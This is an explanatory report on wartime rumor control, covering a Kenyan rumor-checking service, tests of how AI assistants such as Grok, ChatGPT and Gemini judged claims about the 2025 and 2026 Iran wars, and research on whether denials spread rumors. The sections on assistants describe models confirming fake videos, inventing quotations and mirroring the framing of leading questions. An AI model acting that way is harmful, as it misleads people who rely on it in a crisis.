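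Una Hakika handled 369 investigations and interventions in two years, about one every two days. With so few, it could check rumors far more thoroughly than Chicago's operators, who took thousands of calls a day. But it reached fewer people, with 1,591 direct subscribers, or about one in fifteen adults with a mobile phone in the area.

To evaluate Una Hakika, Boyd and colleagues surveyed the same twelve villages in January 2014 and September 2015. The share of people who reported having minimal information about neighboring villages fell by almost 25 points, and news from those villages arrived three to four days sooner. One in ten respondents named it as their most trusted source, behind radio and television but slightly ahead of village meetings. The survey found that residents checked what they heard 6.8 percent more often, although the director told First Draft that checking had "dramatically"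 increased.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The organization evaluated its own work and had no comparison villages without the service. In some places, chiefs called a meeting and respondents volunteered, so the sample probably favored people who already liked the project. Boyd and colleagues warn against attributing the changes to Una Hakika.

The service's effect on violence is even harder to judge. The worst killings stopped after the government sent in a large security force, before the service opened. Fighting between farmers and herders broke out again in the summer of 2015, while the service was running. Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *Learnings from the Sentinel Project*, a later page from one of the organization's funders, still describes a need for more capacity to evaluate impact rigorously. The best-supported finding is that local news improved in a place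 that had very little of it.

### Questions to an assistant as a guide to missing news

A company that runs an AI assistant receives an enormous number of questions directly, without having to send people to listen to conversations in places such as beauty shops. By counting the questions by subject and region, it could learn what people in a war wanted to know but could not find out.

The count would have to include how often a good answer existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 people in a besieged city ask the assistant one morning whether the schools are open, and it finds the city's current list for 98 percent of them, leaving 1,000 without an answer. Another 6,000 ask whether the tap water is safe, and it finds nothing reliable for 90 percent of them, leaving 5,400 without an answer. Although fewer people asked about the water, a reporter or the water company could do more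 good by testing it and publishing the result, which would give the assistant something accurate to repeat.

An AI assistant could keep replying to everyone who asks, even at the volume that made the Bureau's staff stop writing personal replies. But it can't test the water, and if it sent out 5,400 fluent paragraphs about water safety in general, people still wouldn't know whether the water was safe.

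The counts would have an advantage over the wartime rumor files, because the company would also know how many people had asked about everything else. They would still leave out people who don't use the assistant or don't trust it, as the calls to Chicago left out most Black residents. People could also manipulate the counts. An army could have thousands of accounts ask whether a certain bridge was mined, hoping that a newspaper would report the worry, much as people in Ngao reported the trucks. If many people asked whether a minority was hoarding fuel, they might lack figures on fuel, hate the minority, or both.

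The wartime cases suggest that the company should tell users it counts their questions and let them opt out, since people most disliked the secrecy of the American listeners. It should publish only totals, and only for groups large enough that nobody could work out who had asked. The teacher with the ordered papers shows why deleting names isn't enough, and an assistant's records can include locations, times and earlier conversations, which reveal far more than a stack of school papers.

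The company should also not help anyone trace the person behind a question. A promise may not be enough, because a court or a government at war can demand records, so it would be safer to delete the link between users and their questions as soon as the counting is done. Una Hakika stored its anonymized reports on a server in the United States to make them harder for people in Kenya to access without permission. It also opened the dataset to participating communities and outside researchers. This helped them check its work, but it could also have let a hostile reader see which villages were frightened.

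In a war, even an anonymous count of people's questions can be dangerous. If thousands of people in one suburb ask at noon which road west is open, a relief agency could use the count to send buses there, but an army could use it to predict where a line of cars will be that afternoon. The company could delay the figures by a day or publish them only for the whole province, but then the agency wouldn't know in time where to send the buses.

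## How accurately assistants judge claims about a war in progress

The Anti-Lies Bureau could tell worried people who wrote in what Lord Haw-Haw had said because the BBC's monitors transcribed his broadcasts word for word. The Boston clinic could ask the relevant agency about a rumor. Every kind of rumor control except silence requires someone to know the facts, and an AI assistant has to find them in what others have published by the time the user asks.

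Researchers, journalists and fact-checkers tested how accurately assistants judge claims about two recent wars, both during the fighting and afterward. Israel and Iran fought in June 2025. The United States and Israel then attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, starting a war that lasted until a ceasefire on April 8. The results range from alarming to fairly good, largely because the testers asked about different kinds of claims, at different times, and counted errors differently.

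### One video and 312 answers

Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, answers in public when a user tags it beneath a post, so researchers can read its answers. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), draws on about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from June 12 to 15, 2025. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to pick out nearly 130,000 posts about the war. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation or with whether something was real.

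DFRLab sorted the 130,000 posts by topic but did not grade them for accuracy. Its main figure on errors comes from Grok's answers about one AI-generated video, which supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport in ruins and reached more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it challenged users to check it with Grok. They tagged Grok 353 times, and it answered 312. Before X displayed a correction under the video, 31 percent of the answers confirmed that it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3 percent confirmed the damage but named a different airport.

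Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Some answers blamed the damage on a real Houthi missile attack on the airport on May 4. Others said that writing in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only writing was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. A user who read only the reply to their own question had no sign that another user might get the opposite answer.

Grok also said an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv was real, and based its answers on current reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports of strikes on the city were accurate, but they weren't evidence that this video was genuine.

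Grok was more careful about a rumor that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it could not verify this. That was acceptable, but it would have been better to tell users that the post's author had made the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke, which anyone could have found by scrolling back through his posts.

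Other assistants also had trouble with pictures from that war. For NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), reporters asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude similar questions. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image did not come from the current conflict, but then attributed it to the wrong military operation. Claude said it could not tell whether the material was authentic. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that a month earlier, people who asked assistants about the fighting between India and Pakistan also received new falsehoods.

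### Pictures and statements

An assistant can look up a written claim because other people who write about it tend to use the same names and words. To check a picture, it has to work out where and on what day the picture was taken, and the accompanying post may describe it falsely. A human checker usually searches for earlier copies of the image and compares the buildings and street signs with maps. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, told NPR that chatbots are good at recognizing objects and patterns, such as the kinds of buildings and cars typical of a place. Those details can suggest a country, but they don't show whether the picture is recent.

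*Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, by the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, describes many failures of this kind from the 2026 war. In one widely shared video, missiles fell in an even pattern like rain and landed silently, both signs of AI generation. Grok gave different wrong answers to users who asked about the video in English and in Arabic. In English, it called the video real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date. In Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza.

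Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question. He advised users to avoid "Is this real?" and ask for something narrower, such as a list of visible objects or the text of any signs. The advice is sensible, but Grok can misread text too. When users asked it what was written on a missile in a doctored image, it answered "Death to Israel", but the words were "In memory of Epstein Island victims". Missiles in propaganda pictures often carry slogans like "Death to Israel", so Grok probably filled in a common slogan, much as the people in Allport and Postman's chains changed the detail of the razor to fit what they expected.

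Most of the AI errors that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published in August 2026 also involve pictures. Since February, its reporters had asked several models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own article on it. In the first five months, they recorded 33 major errors before publication and six after it. By a count of Full Fact's list, 27 of the 33 errors recorded before publication concern a photograph, a video or a fake image.

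Several errors involved the Iran war. Grok said that a video of a fire near Glasgow's main railway station showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also misidentified the video, saying that it matched a clip an Israeli broadcaster had posted on October 26, 2024, and naming the street in Tel Aviv. A reader would reasonably take the date and street name as evidence that someone had checked.

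Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests that users made to Grok on X in January and February 2026, nearly all before the war began. Among those Grok answered, about 90 percent concerned the truth of a stated claim, and only 5 percent concerned whether an image or video was authentic. The share about images and video may well rise in a war, when people are passing videos around. But Full Fact and Factnameh chose claims that seemed worth debunking, so the errors they found come from harder material than an average user's question.

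### Counting errors and measuring error rates

Full Fact's list, like the wartime rumor files, has no denominator, so it shows what kinds of mistakes assistants make but not how often they make them. The 33 errors before publication consist of 60 wrong answers, because several models often got the same claim wrong. Those 60 would be 24 percent of all answers if Full Fact had asked its five models about 50 claims, but 6 percent if it had asked them about 200.

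OpenAI and Google objected to the test for other reasons. Full Fact had reached the models through an application programming interface, or API, which software developers use to build their own products. OpenAI replied that this was not how people typically use ChatGPT, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts when it could have supplied the image and video files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. X did not reply.

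OpenAI makes a good point about the links, because a model that can't open a link has to guess from the question. Google's complaint about old models is partly fair. Full Fact used three Gemini models, and the newest, 3.1 Pro, made seven errors before publication, compared with ten for 2.5 Pro and eleven for 2.5 Flash. Seven is still a lot for one model. Google's retest is weak evidence because the company ran it after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles on those claims were already online and available to Gemini.

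To measure how often an assistant is right, researchers have to choose the questions without knowing how it will answer them. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered the English-language requests that X users made to the assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The latest version of the study counts 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren. The researchers hired three professional fact-checkers, who rated 188 of the posts that users had asked about. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time.

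Grok agreed with fact-checkers 57.9 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Two professionals give the same post different ratings about four times in ten, so an assistant can't agree with all of them. The gap was much larger in an earlier version of the study, with 100 posts, where Grok's rate was 54.5 percent and the rate between fact-checkers was 64.0 percent. The small gap in the newer version is encouraging, but its size evidently depends a good deal on which posts are in the sample.

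Similar rates of agreement can also hide different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 posts are clearly true or clearly false and the other 80 are arguable. Two fact-checkers agree on all 20 clear posts and half of the arguable ones, for a total of 60. An assistant gets five of the clear posts wrong but happens to match one of the fact-checkers on 43 of the arguable ones, for a total of 58. The totals are nearly equal, but the assistant has told people five plain falsehoods that neither fact-checker would have told them.

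In the earlier version, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 percent, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one of them was probably badly wrong. Most of their other disagreements were milder.

Those posts were mainly about politics, economics and current events, and probably few users were asking about a battle an hour old. The study also bears on the companies' complaint about developer interfaces (APIs). In the earlier version, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers more often when the researchers used the API than when it replied publicly on X. For Grok, at least, testing through an API doesn't seem to make the model look worse than it is.

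### The test of July 2026

NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions about 15 foreign propaganda stories, all of which had first spread since December 2025. For each story, they asked one neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and one leading question that assumed the story was true. For example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, and pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

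In mid-July, NewsGuard typed the questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR then checked whether each of the 180 answers opened with an accurate yes or no or a challenge to the false premise, whether it analyzed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunking, one that did none was a complete failure, and the rest were "muddled".

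The three-quarters of answers that corrected the story met this strict standard, which excluded answers that repeated the story and expressed doubt only near the end. All six chatbots recognized that the question about the monastery was misleading.

When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it used a more lenient standard for both. A chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so one good link among several bad ones was enough to pass. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines.

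The AI summaries did worse than the links below them. Google's appeared for all but three of the questions and usually debunked the story, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half. NPR also cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were made up.

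Google disagreed with NPR's method, saying that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo, whose summaries ranked between Google's and Bing's, made a similar criticism. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, did not respond. Google is right that few people ask about a petition in Taiwan or a monastery in Ukraine, but people who have just heard such a story most need a good answer.

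The test is too small to rank the chatbots. If a chatbot debunks the false claim in 75 percent of 30 questions, the margin of error from chance alone is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The true margin is wider because the questions come in pairs, each about a single story, and a chatbot that finds a good article for one question will probably find it for the other.

| | When | Assistants | What the testers asked about | Result |
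|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | June 2025 | Grok on X | One AI-generated video, 312 answers | 31% confirmed it before X displayed a correction |
| Renault and colleagues | February to September 2025 | Grok-3 on X | 188 posts that users had questioned | Agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time |
| Full Fact | Five months from February 2026 | ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models, by API | Claims it was about to debunk | 39 major errors, out of an unknown number of questions |
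| NPR | July 2026 | Six chatbots with web access | 30 questions on 15 false stories | About 75% debunked |

All of these tests ended before September 2026, so they don't cover models released since then. NewsGuard's most recent quarterly audit, from May, tested ChatGPT-5.2. Newer models may well do better, particularly with pictures, but they still can't draw on reports that haven't been written yet.

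### How the user asks

NPR's test used equal numbers of neutral and leading questions, while Full Fact used only neutral ones. NewsGuard's regular audits add a third kind, written as if by someone who wants help spreading the falsehood. It matters if an assistant writes a fake news article on request, but that is weak evidence of what it tells a person who wants the truth. Error rates from NewsGuard's audits therefore can't be compared directly with those from NPR's test.

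The rate also depends on the assistant. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude repeated false claims in 10 percent of its answers and Gemini in 17 percent, while ChatGPT and Meta's Llama did so in 40 percent, according to Dataconomy (2025). Much of the wartime evidence concerns Grok, because its answers are public and easy to collect, and those findings may not apply to other assistants.

Leading questions are harder because they already contain a version of events. Factnameh reports that when it audited five language models with a group called Gazzetta, some models resisted a question's framing and others mirrored it. A model that mirrors a question adopts its vocabulary and its account of cause and effect, so a small change in wording can change both the answer and the sources. People on opposite sides of a war will word their questions differently, so such an assistant may tell each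 side what it already believed.

Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online claims, suggested to NPR that users follow up an assistant's first answer by asking it to look at the evidence and the sources and summarize them. He said the second answer is usually better. Asking takes a few seconds, but users first have to suspect that the first answer needs checking.

### The first hours

Grok answers quickly. In Wack and Warren's sample, half of its replies came within 59 seconds of the question. Human checking on X, through Community Notes, takes much longer. Volunteers write the notes, which appear beneath a post once enough other volunteers rate them helpful. When a note appeared, it typically came 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Of the 968 questioned posts that eventually displayed a note, only 55 had one when the first question came in.

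So the first people to ask about a post nearly always get an answer that doesn't draw on any human fact-check. Full Fact's reporters asked their questions at a similar point, after finishing their own article but before publishing it. NPR's testers asked about stories that were up to seven months old and that NewsGuard had already investigated. That difference probably explains much of the gap between Full Fact's long list of errors and NPR's fairly good score, though the pictures in Full Fact's test must also explain some of it.

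Comparing answers about one claim at different times gives better evidence, because the claim stays the same. DFRLab was able to do this with the airport video. The earliest screenshot showing a Community Note under the video is from 2:39 p.m. Eastern, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, and its answers became more accurate, although some still described the footage as looking real.

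Full Fact asked the models its questions again after publishing. Every model that had misjudged a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window now got it right, and so did the models that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. But five other errors each persisted in at least one model. Grok corrected a quotation it had invented for Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

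### Who checks for the assistant

Grok's use of the fact-checking service Factnameh shows how quickly an assistant can come to depend on a few people. ASL19, which publishes Factnameh, reports in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* that Grok mentioned the service three times on February 27, 2026, the day before the war began. Grok mentioned it 147 times on February 28 and 214 times on March 1. By April 8 the count had reached 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and reports during those weeks.

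About two-thirds of the 560 mentions came on the first two days of the war, so a fact-checker that works fast enough can reach people through an assistant within hours. Grok also let one editorial team writing in Persian answer strangers in 17 languages, which it could not have done otherwise. The count does not show how often Grok represented Factnameh's findings correctly, and it is small compared with Grok's output. Grok published nearly 130,000 posts about a war in four days of June 2025. If it posted at a similar rate in 2026, it mentioned Factnameh in well under 1% of its replies.

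Experiments outside wartime also suggest that assistants need fact-checking done by others. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact's fact-checkers had given. The models struggled, but did better when the researchers supplied selected evidence. Having six ratings makes the task hard, since the choice between "Mostly True" and "Half True" can be subjective. On the first day of most wars, questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and Morgan Wack told NPR that assistants give inaccurate information more often under those conditions.

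When an assistant lacks reliable information, it can repeat false claims from the social network it runs on. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that Grok gave a wrong answer when users asked about footage of a bombed girls' school in Iran, and that the answer seemed to follow a story other users were already spreading on X.

Fact-checking organizations have an interest in showing that assistants need them. But a note by volunteers changed Grok's answers at 2:40 that afternoon, and DFRLab had nothing to gain from the change.

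The assistants may also be reducing the supply of human checks. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how much people would have used Community Notes if X had never introduced Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, users requested fewer notes than projected, and fewer contributors wrote and rated them. Something else could have changed on X in those months, and Renault and colleagues, who also noticed a decline, say they can't show that Grok caused it. Grok is still a plausible cause, because a user who gets an answer in a minute has less reason to ask volunteers for one.

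AI contributors also write notes, and by early January 2026 they were producing about 18 percent of those X displayed, up from 11 percent in December. If Grok cites an AI-written note, it may be relying on another model that searched the same web.

Some fact-checkers, like some news publishers, also block AI companies' software from their sites. In a global survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6 percent of fact-checking organizations said they did so, and another 22.6 percent didn't know whether they did. An organization may have good reasons to block it, such as wanting readers to visit its own site, but during a war an assistant that can't read the fact-check may base its answer on the rumor.

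### A test of the first day

None of these studies shows whether assistants are accurate enough in the first day of an event. DFRLab measured errors on one video, Renault and colleagues used mostly peacetime posts, Full Fact published no error rate, and NPR used stories that someone had already debunked. To settle the question, a test would have to collect claims before anyone knew which were true.

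When a war or an attack begins, the testers would draw a random sample of the claims people are asking about. The sample would cover several languages and match the mix of text and pictures in people's questions. The testers would put each claim to the ordinary consumer version of each assistant after one hour, six hours, 24 hours and a week. They would word each question both neutrally and as a believer in the claim would. They would ask each question several times, because Grok's answers about the airport show that a single answer can depend on chance.

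The testers would also save the web pages available at each hour. Months later, a panel of experts who had not seen the assistants' answers would decide whether each claim was true and what a careful person could have known from those pages at the time. If the pages already showed that a video was old, an assistant that answered "I can't verify this" would be marked as having missed available evidence. If the pages showed nothing about the video's age, that answer would be marked right, and a confident "false" would count as a guess even if it turned out to be correct.

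In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments in the first days of the 2026 war and gave models only the news that was public at each one. They then asked 42 questions about how the war would develop, with answers that could be checked against later events. This tested forecasting rather than rumor checking, but limiting models to the news available at the time would work for testing both.

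The sample has to be large enough to tell a good assistant from a poor one. A sample of 400 claims would be enough, because an error rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The claims should come from several events, because 400 claims about one battle could all depend on the same two or three reporters.

The testers would compare each assistant with what the user would otherwise have seen at that hour, such as the first page of search results. An assistant that is wrong 10 percent of the time is an improvement if the search results are wrong 20 percent of the time. For claims that people act on at once, such as which border crossing is open, the testers should compare the assistant with the official list. They should publish these standards before the event, since a company that already knows its score could choose a standard that its assistant passes.

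## Whether denying a rumor spreads it

An assistant that has correctly judged a rumor to be false still has to decide whether to repeat it in order to deny it. The rumor clinics printed each rumor and then refuted it, and the Office of War Information warned that this could introduce the rumor to people who had never heard it. Neither measured whether this happened. Psychologists have since tested for the effect many times, usually calling it "backfire".

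### Three meanings of "backfire"

Researchers and journalists use the word for three different effects, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

| Effect | How a denial would cause it | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | People forget the denial, but the claim now sounds familiar and so seems true | After a delay, people who read the denial believe the claim more than similar people who did not |
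| Hardening | People defend a belief that the denial threatens | Committed believers who read the denial believe the claim more than equally committed people who did not |
| Exposure | The denial brings the claim to people who had never heard it | People who know the claim only from the denial believe it or repeat it more than people who never met it |

Denying a rumor can backfire through familiarity, hardening, or exposure. Suppose a newspaper denies that an army poisoned a town's wells. Familiarity misleads a reader who forgets the denial within two weeks but still recognizes the story, and takes it for something he once learned. Hardening occurs when a reader who hates the army decides that it would not have bothered to deny a false story. Exposure occurs when the denial reaches a woman who had never heard the rumor. She believes the denial and mentions it to her sister, who remembers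 only the claim that the wells were poisoned. Exposure can therefore spread a rumor even when the denial persuades everyone who reads it.

Measuring any of the three effects requires a comparison with people who read no denial. If 30 percent of readers still believe the story about the wells after reading the denial, it failed to persuade that 30 percent. It backfired only if fewer than 30 percent would have believed the story without it.

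### The Anti-Haw-Haw League

On June 6, 1940, Bill Greig, a columnist at the *Daily Mirror*, launched an Anti-Haw-Haw League. Readers pledged never to listen to Lord Haw-Haw again, to refuse to hear his name, and to stop harmful rumors with ridicule and facts. The newspaper issued stickers for their radio sets. According to *Confronting Lord Haw–Haw*, Greig announced the first anti-Haw-Haw street, in Lewisham, within four days, and by June 19 the League claimed 50,000 pledges.

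A Home Intelligence report from Bristol blamed the campaign for an increase in listening to Haw-Haw. The OWI would have expected this, but the report is weak evidence. It is dated June 12, six days after the launch, and France was collapsing that week, which gave people a strong reason to try every station they could find. Haw-Haw was also already well known. In March the BBC had estimated that German propaganda stations had 18 million occasional British listeners, besides the regular ones, and in February a mynah bird that imitated him had been the star of a caged-bird exhibition. The report may also have been biased, because Home Intelligence belonged to the Ministry of Information, which Greig had just accused of failing to act against Haw-Haw.

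The 50,000 pledges don't show that the League worked, since the signers may have included people who had never listened and people who kept listening.

Greig's column is a clearer case of exposing new readers to a rumor. On June 7 it mentioned three of the town-clock stories, so *Mirror* readers everywhere could learn a rumor that had been local. The story later turned up in other towns, but it might have spread there without the *Mirror*, because people in Darlington were already telling it two days before the column appeared.

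In February 1940 the BBC aired *The Ear of Britain*, a radio documentary meant to discredit the German broadcasts. It drew attention to Haw-Haw, but it also told listeners about the BBC's transcripts, and more of them began asking for copies to check the official account.

### Familiarity

People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

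Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, describe the illusory truth effect as robust when people see a claim without a correction. They found little or no support for the idea that repeating a claim inside a denial makes people believe it more. They also cite an experiment in which rating statements for accuracy eliminated the effect, at least for statements participants knew to be false.

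The fear that denying a rumor can strengthen it by making it more familiar comes largely from two studies by Skurnik and colleagues. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, explain why neither study is conclusive. In the 2005 study, older adults who had been told several times that a claim was false were more likely to remember it as true three days later than those told only once. Younger adults did not show this effect. But the study had no comparison group that never saw the claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of the older adults believed a claim after three denials and 30 percent after one. If 50 percent would have believed it without any denial, then both one and three denials reduced belief.

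In the other study, which did have a comparison group, people who read a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine had a worse attitude toward the vaccine than people who had not seen it. Skurnik and colleagues never published that study, so it is hard to evaluate. When another team tested the flyer in 2013, it reduced misconceptions, and a version with only the facts did worst of the formats they tried.

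Later attempts to produce the backfire effect have also failed. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* added a condition that should have been ideal for it. Participants read vaccine myths labeled as myths, with no facts to remember in their place, and answered questions again a week later. The paper reports that the effect did not replicate. According to Wack, Allan and colleagues, *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* also reports a failure to replicate it.

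### Hardening

The best-known evidence that corrections can harden false beliefs concerns the Iraq war. In a 2010 paper, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. In their second experiment, this happened only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. *Processing political misinformation* reports that Nyhan and Reifler attributed the difference to conservatives caring less about the war by 2006 than they had in 2005.

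In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) then tested on a much larger scale whether corrections harden beliefs. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected claims on 52 polarized issues, chosen because people should resist correction most on them. No correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), beliefs moved significantly toward the facts on 85 percent of the issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives.

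Poynter (2016) reports that an earlier version of the work, which covered 36 issues, did find one case of backfire, again on the weapons in Iraq. Nyhan and Reifler had found hardening on the same question, so this result is harder to dismiss as chance than backfire on a new topic would be. Still, one claim that sometimes produces the effect is a poor reason to stop correcting all the others.

Poor measurement may account for many of the other reported cases. In the 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found backfire in 37 percent of the results that relied on a single question, compared with 8 percent of those that used several. Answers to a single question vary by chance. A man whose belief in a rumor is about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 may click 1 on Monday, read a denial, and click 3 on Friday. He then appears to believe the rumor more strongly, although his opinion never changed.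 Studies that pick out small groups after seeing the results are especially likely to find people like him.

These experiments suggest that denials rarely harden belief in a rumor, but most took place in peacetime, with people who had little to lose by being wrong. A mother who has just heard that the army abandoned her son's unit may react differently to an official denial, and the experiments included no one in her position.

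### People who had never heard the rumor

Ecker and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to testing the OWI's complaint. They chose false claims that almost nobody knew and showed some participants only a denial, which consisted of the claim marked with a red cross and the word "FALSE". They left out any explanation because it would have made the denial easier to remember. A week later, participants answered questions that measured how far their reasoning agreed with the claims, without repeating them. A comparison group answered the same questions without having seen the claims or the denials.

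| | No claim and no denial | Denial only, a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| Experiment 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| Experiment 3, with an easy distracting task | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| Experiment 3, with a hard distracting task | 5.11 | 5.08 |

Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean reasoning closer to the false claim. In the first experiment, the denial had a small backfire effect, raising scores by about a third of a point. The larger second experiment found no backfire, and in one condition of the third, the denial still helped a week later. The three experiments had 1,718 participants in total, and Ecker and colleagues calculate that the combined reasoning data are about nine times more likely if denials don't backfire than if they do.

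In the second experiment, a denial had some lasting value for people who already knew the claim, but almost none for people who didn't. Among participants who had first seen the claim by itself, those who then saw the denial scored 4.98 a week later, and those who didn't scored 5.51. People who had seen only the denial scored 3.65 if they answered within minutes and 4.99 if they answered after a week, when they were no better off than people who had seen nothing.

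This is reassuring for newspapers, but less so than it looks, because even a very small effect can matter when most readers have never heard the rumor. If a denial fully convinced 2 percent of those readers that the rumor was true, moving them from the middle of the scale to the top, the group's average would rise by only 0.1. Across the three experiments, the averages were 5.06 without the denial and 5.01 with it, and the margin of error barely allows for a rise of 0.1. When Ecker and colleagues asked directly about belief, people who had seen the denial scored 0.3 points lower than those who had not, which makes even that small rise less likely.

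The comparison group also had to guess about claims it had never seen. Outside an experiment, people who haven't heard a rumor aren't asked to judge it, and they can't repeat it. None of these experiments measured how many participants later told someone else about the claims they had read. The part of the OWI's warning about the spread of rumors, rather than belief in them, therefore remains largely untested.

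The most recent replication, *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026), used real rumors. It surveyed people in the United States, France and South Africa before and after the 2024 Paris Olympics. Participants rated three false posts about the Games, such as one about dyeing the Seine blue, and then learned that the posts were false. About three weeks later, they rated those posts again, along with three false posts they had not seen.

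The 606 people who finished both surveys rated the old falsehoods 3.86 and the new ones 3.79, on a scale where 6 means very inaccurate. The difference could be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from a backfire effect. Such a small difference also means that the fact-checks had almost no lasting benefit on average, although two of the six claims, about COVID-19 vaccination and an energy drink, stayed less believable.

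Wack and colleagues found one small side effect of debunking. Participants guessed that about 56 in 100 of their fellow citizens would accept a claim they had seen debunked, compared with 54 in 100 for a new one. The result was clear only among the Americans. If it holds elsewhere, a column of refuted hate rumors might make readers slightly too pessimistic about how many of their neighbors would believe them.

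### Putting the fact first

Some researchers have advised writers to open with the fact and mention the false claim afterward, or not at all. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared these formats in four experiments.

In the first experiment, with 588 Americans, starting with the fact rather than the myth helped on one question. Participants who read the fact first estimated that 89 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while those who read the myth first said 77 percent. The correct figure in the materials was 97 percent. The order made no difference to their other answers. It also made no difference among 1,002 students in an online course, or among 99 people who answered questions immediately after reading. In the last experiment, 197 university students answered after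 one or three weeks, and starting with the myth worked slightly better.

In that last experiment, leaving the myth out worked about as well as the usual format, which supports the OWI's approach. But the experiment's text still contradicted the myths directly. For example, it said that alcohol harms sleep rather than denying that alcohol promotes it. The OWI's material was more general and did not directly contradict the rumors.

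Stating a fact may also have a more lasting effect than denying a rumor. In the Olympic study, where a rating of 1 meant very accurate, participants who had learned that a true post was true rated it 2.20 three weeks later, compared with 3.40 for true posts they were seeing for the first time. That gap is about 17 times as large as the corresponding gap for false posts, probably because familiarity strengthens the memory of a confirmation but works against the memory of a denial. However, the students who read only facts did no better at rejecting the myths, so the advantage is unproved.

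Ecker and colleagues recommend stating the false claim only once, because repeating it further makes it more familiar without making the correction clearer. They also warn that an accurate denial can still repeat a harmful way of looking at a subject. The Oregon officials made this mistake when they announced that no Black families had applied for the new housing, and changing the order of their sentences would not have fixed it.

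### When the person asking already knows the rumor

A private denial doesn't spread the rumor to anyone new, since the user has just asked about it. In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, a denial still did some good after a week for people in the user's position. Because the user is asking whether the rumor is true, repeating it is probably less risky than it would be for someone skimming headlines.

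Public replies are different because strangers can read them. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges between X users and Grok from March to May 2025. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. In 79.8 percent of cases, the user had called on Grok inside an existing thread, so most onlookers had probably seen the original claim before Grok's answer.

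In the other fifth, the user's request began a thread. A user who starts a thread by asking Grok whether a city has fallen exposes her own followers to the rumor, whatever Grok replies.

A few replies may have had enormous audiences that the median doesn't reflect. Only 17.8 percent of the requests were for verification and only 9.5 percent of the exchanges concerned war, and Bobek and colleagues give no separate audience figure for either group. But even many replies at once may add little to a rumor's audience. If each of Grok's 312 answers about the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport had drawn 44 views, the total would have been about 14,000, or 0.2 percent of the video's 6.8 million.

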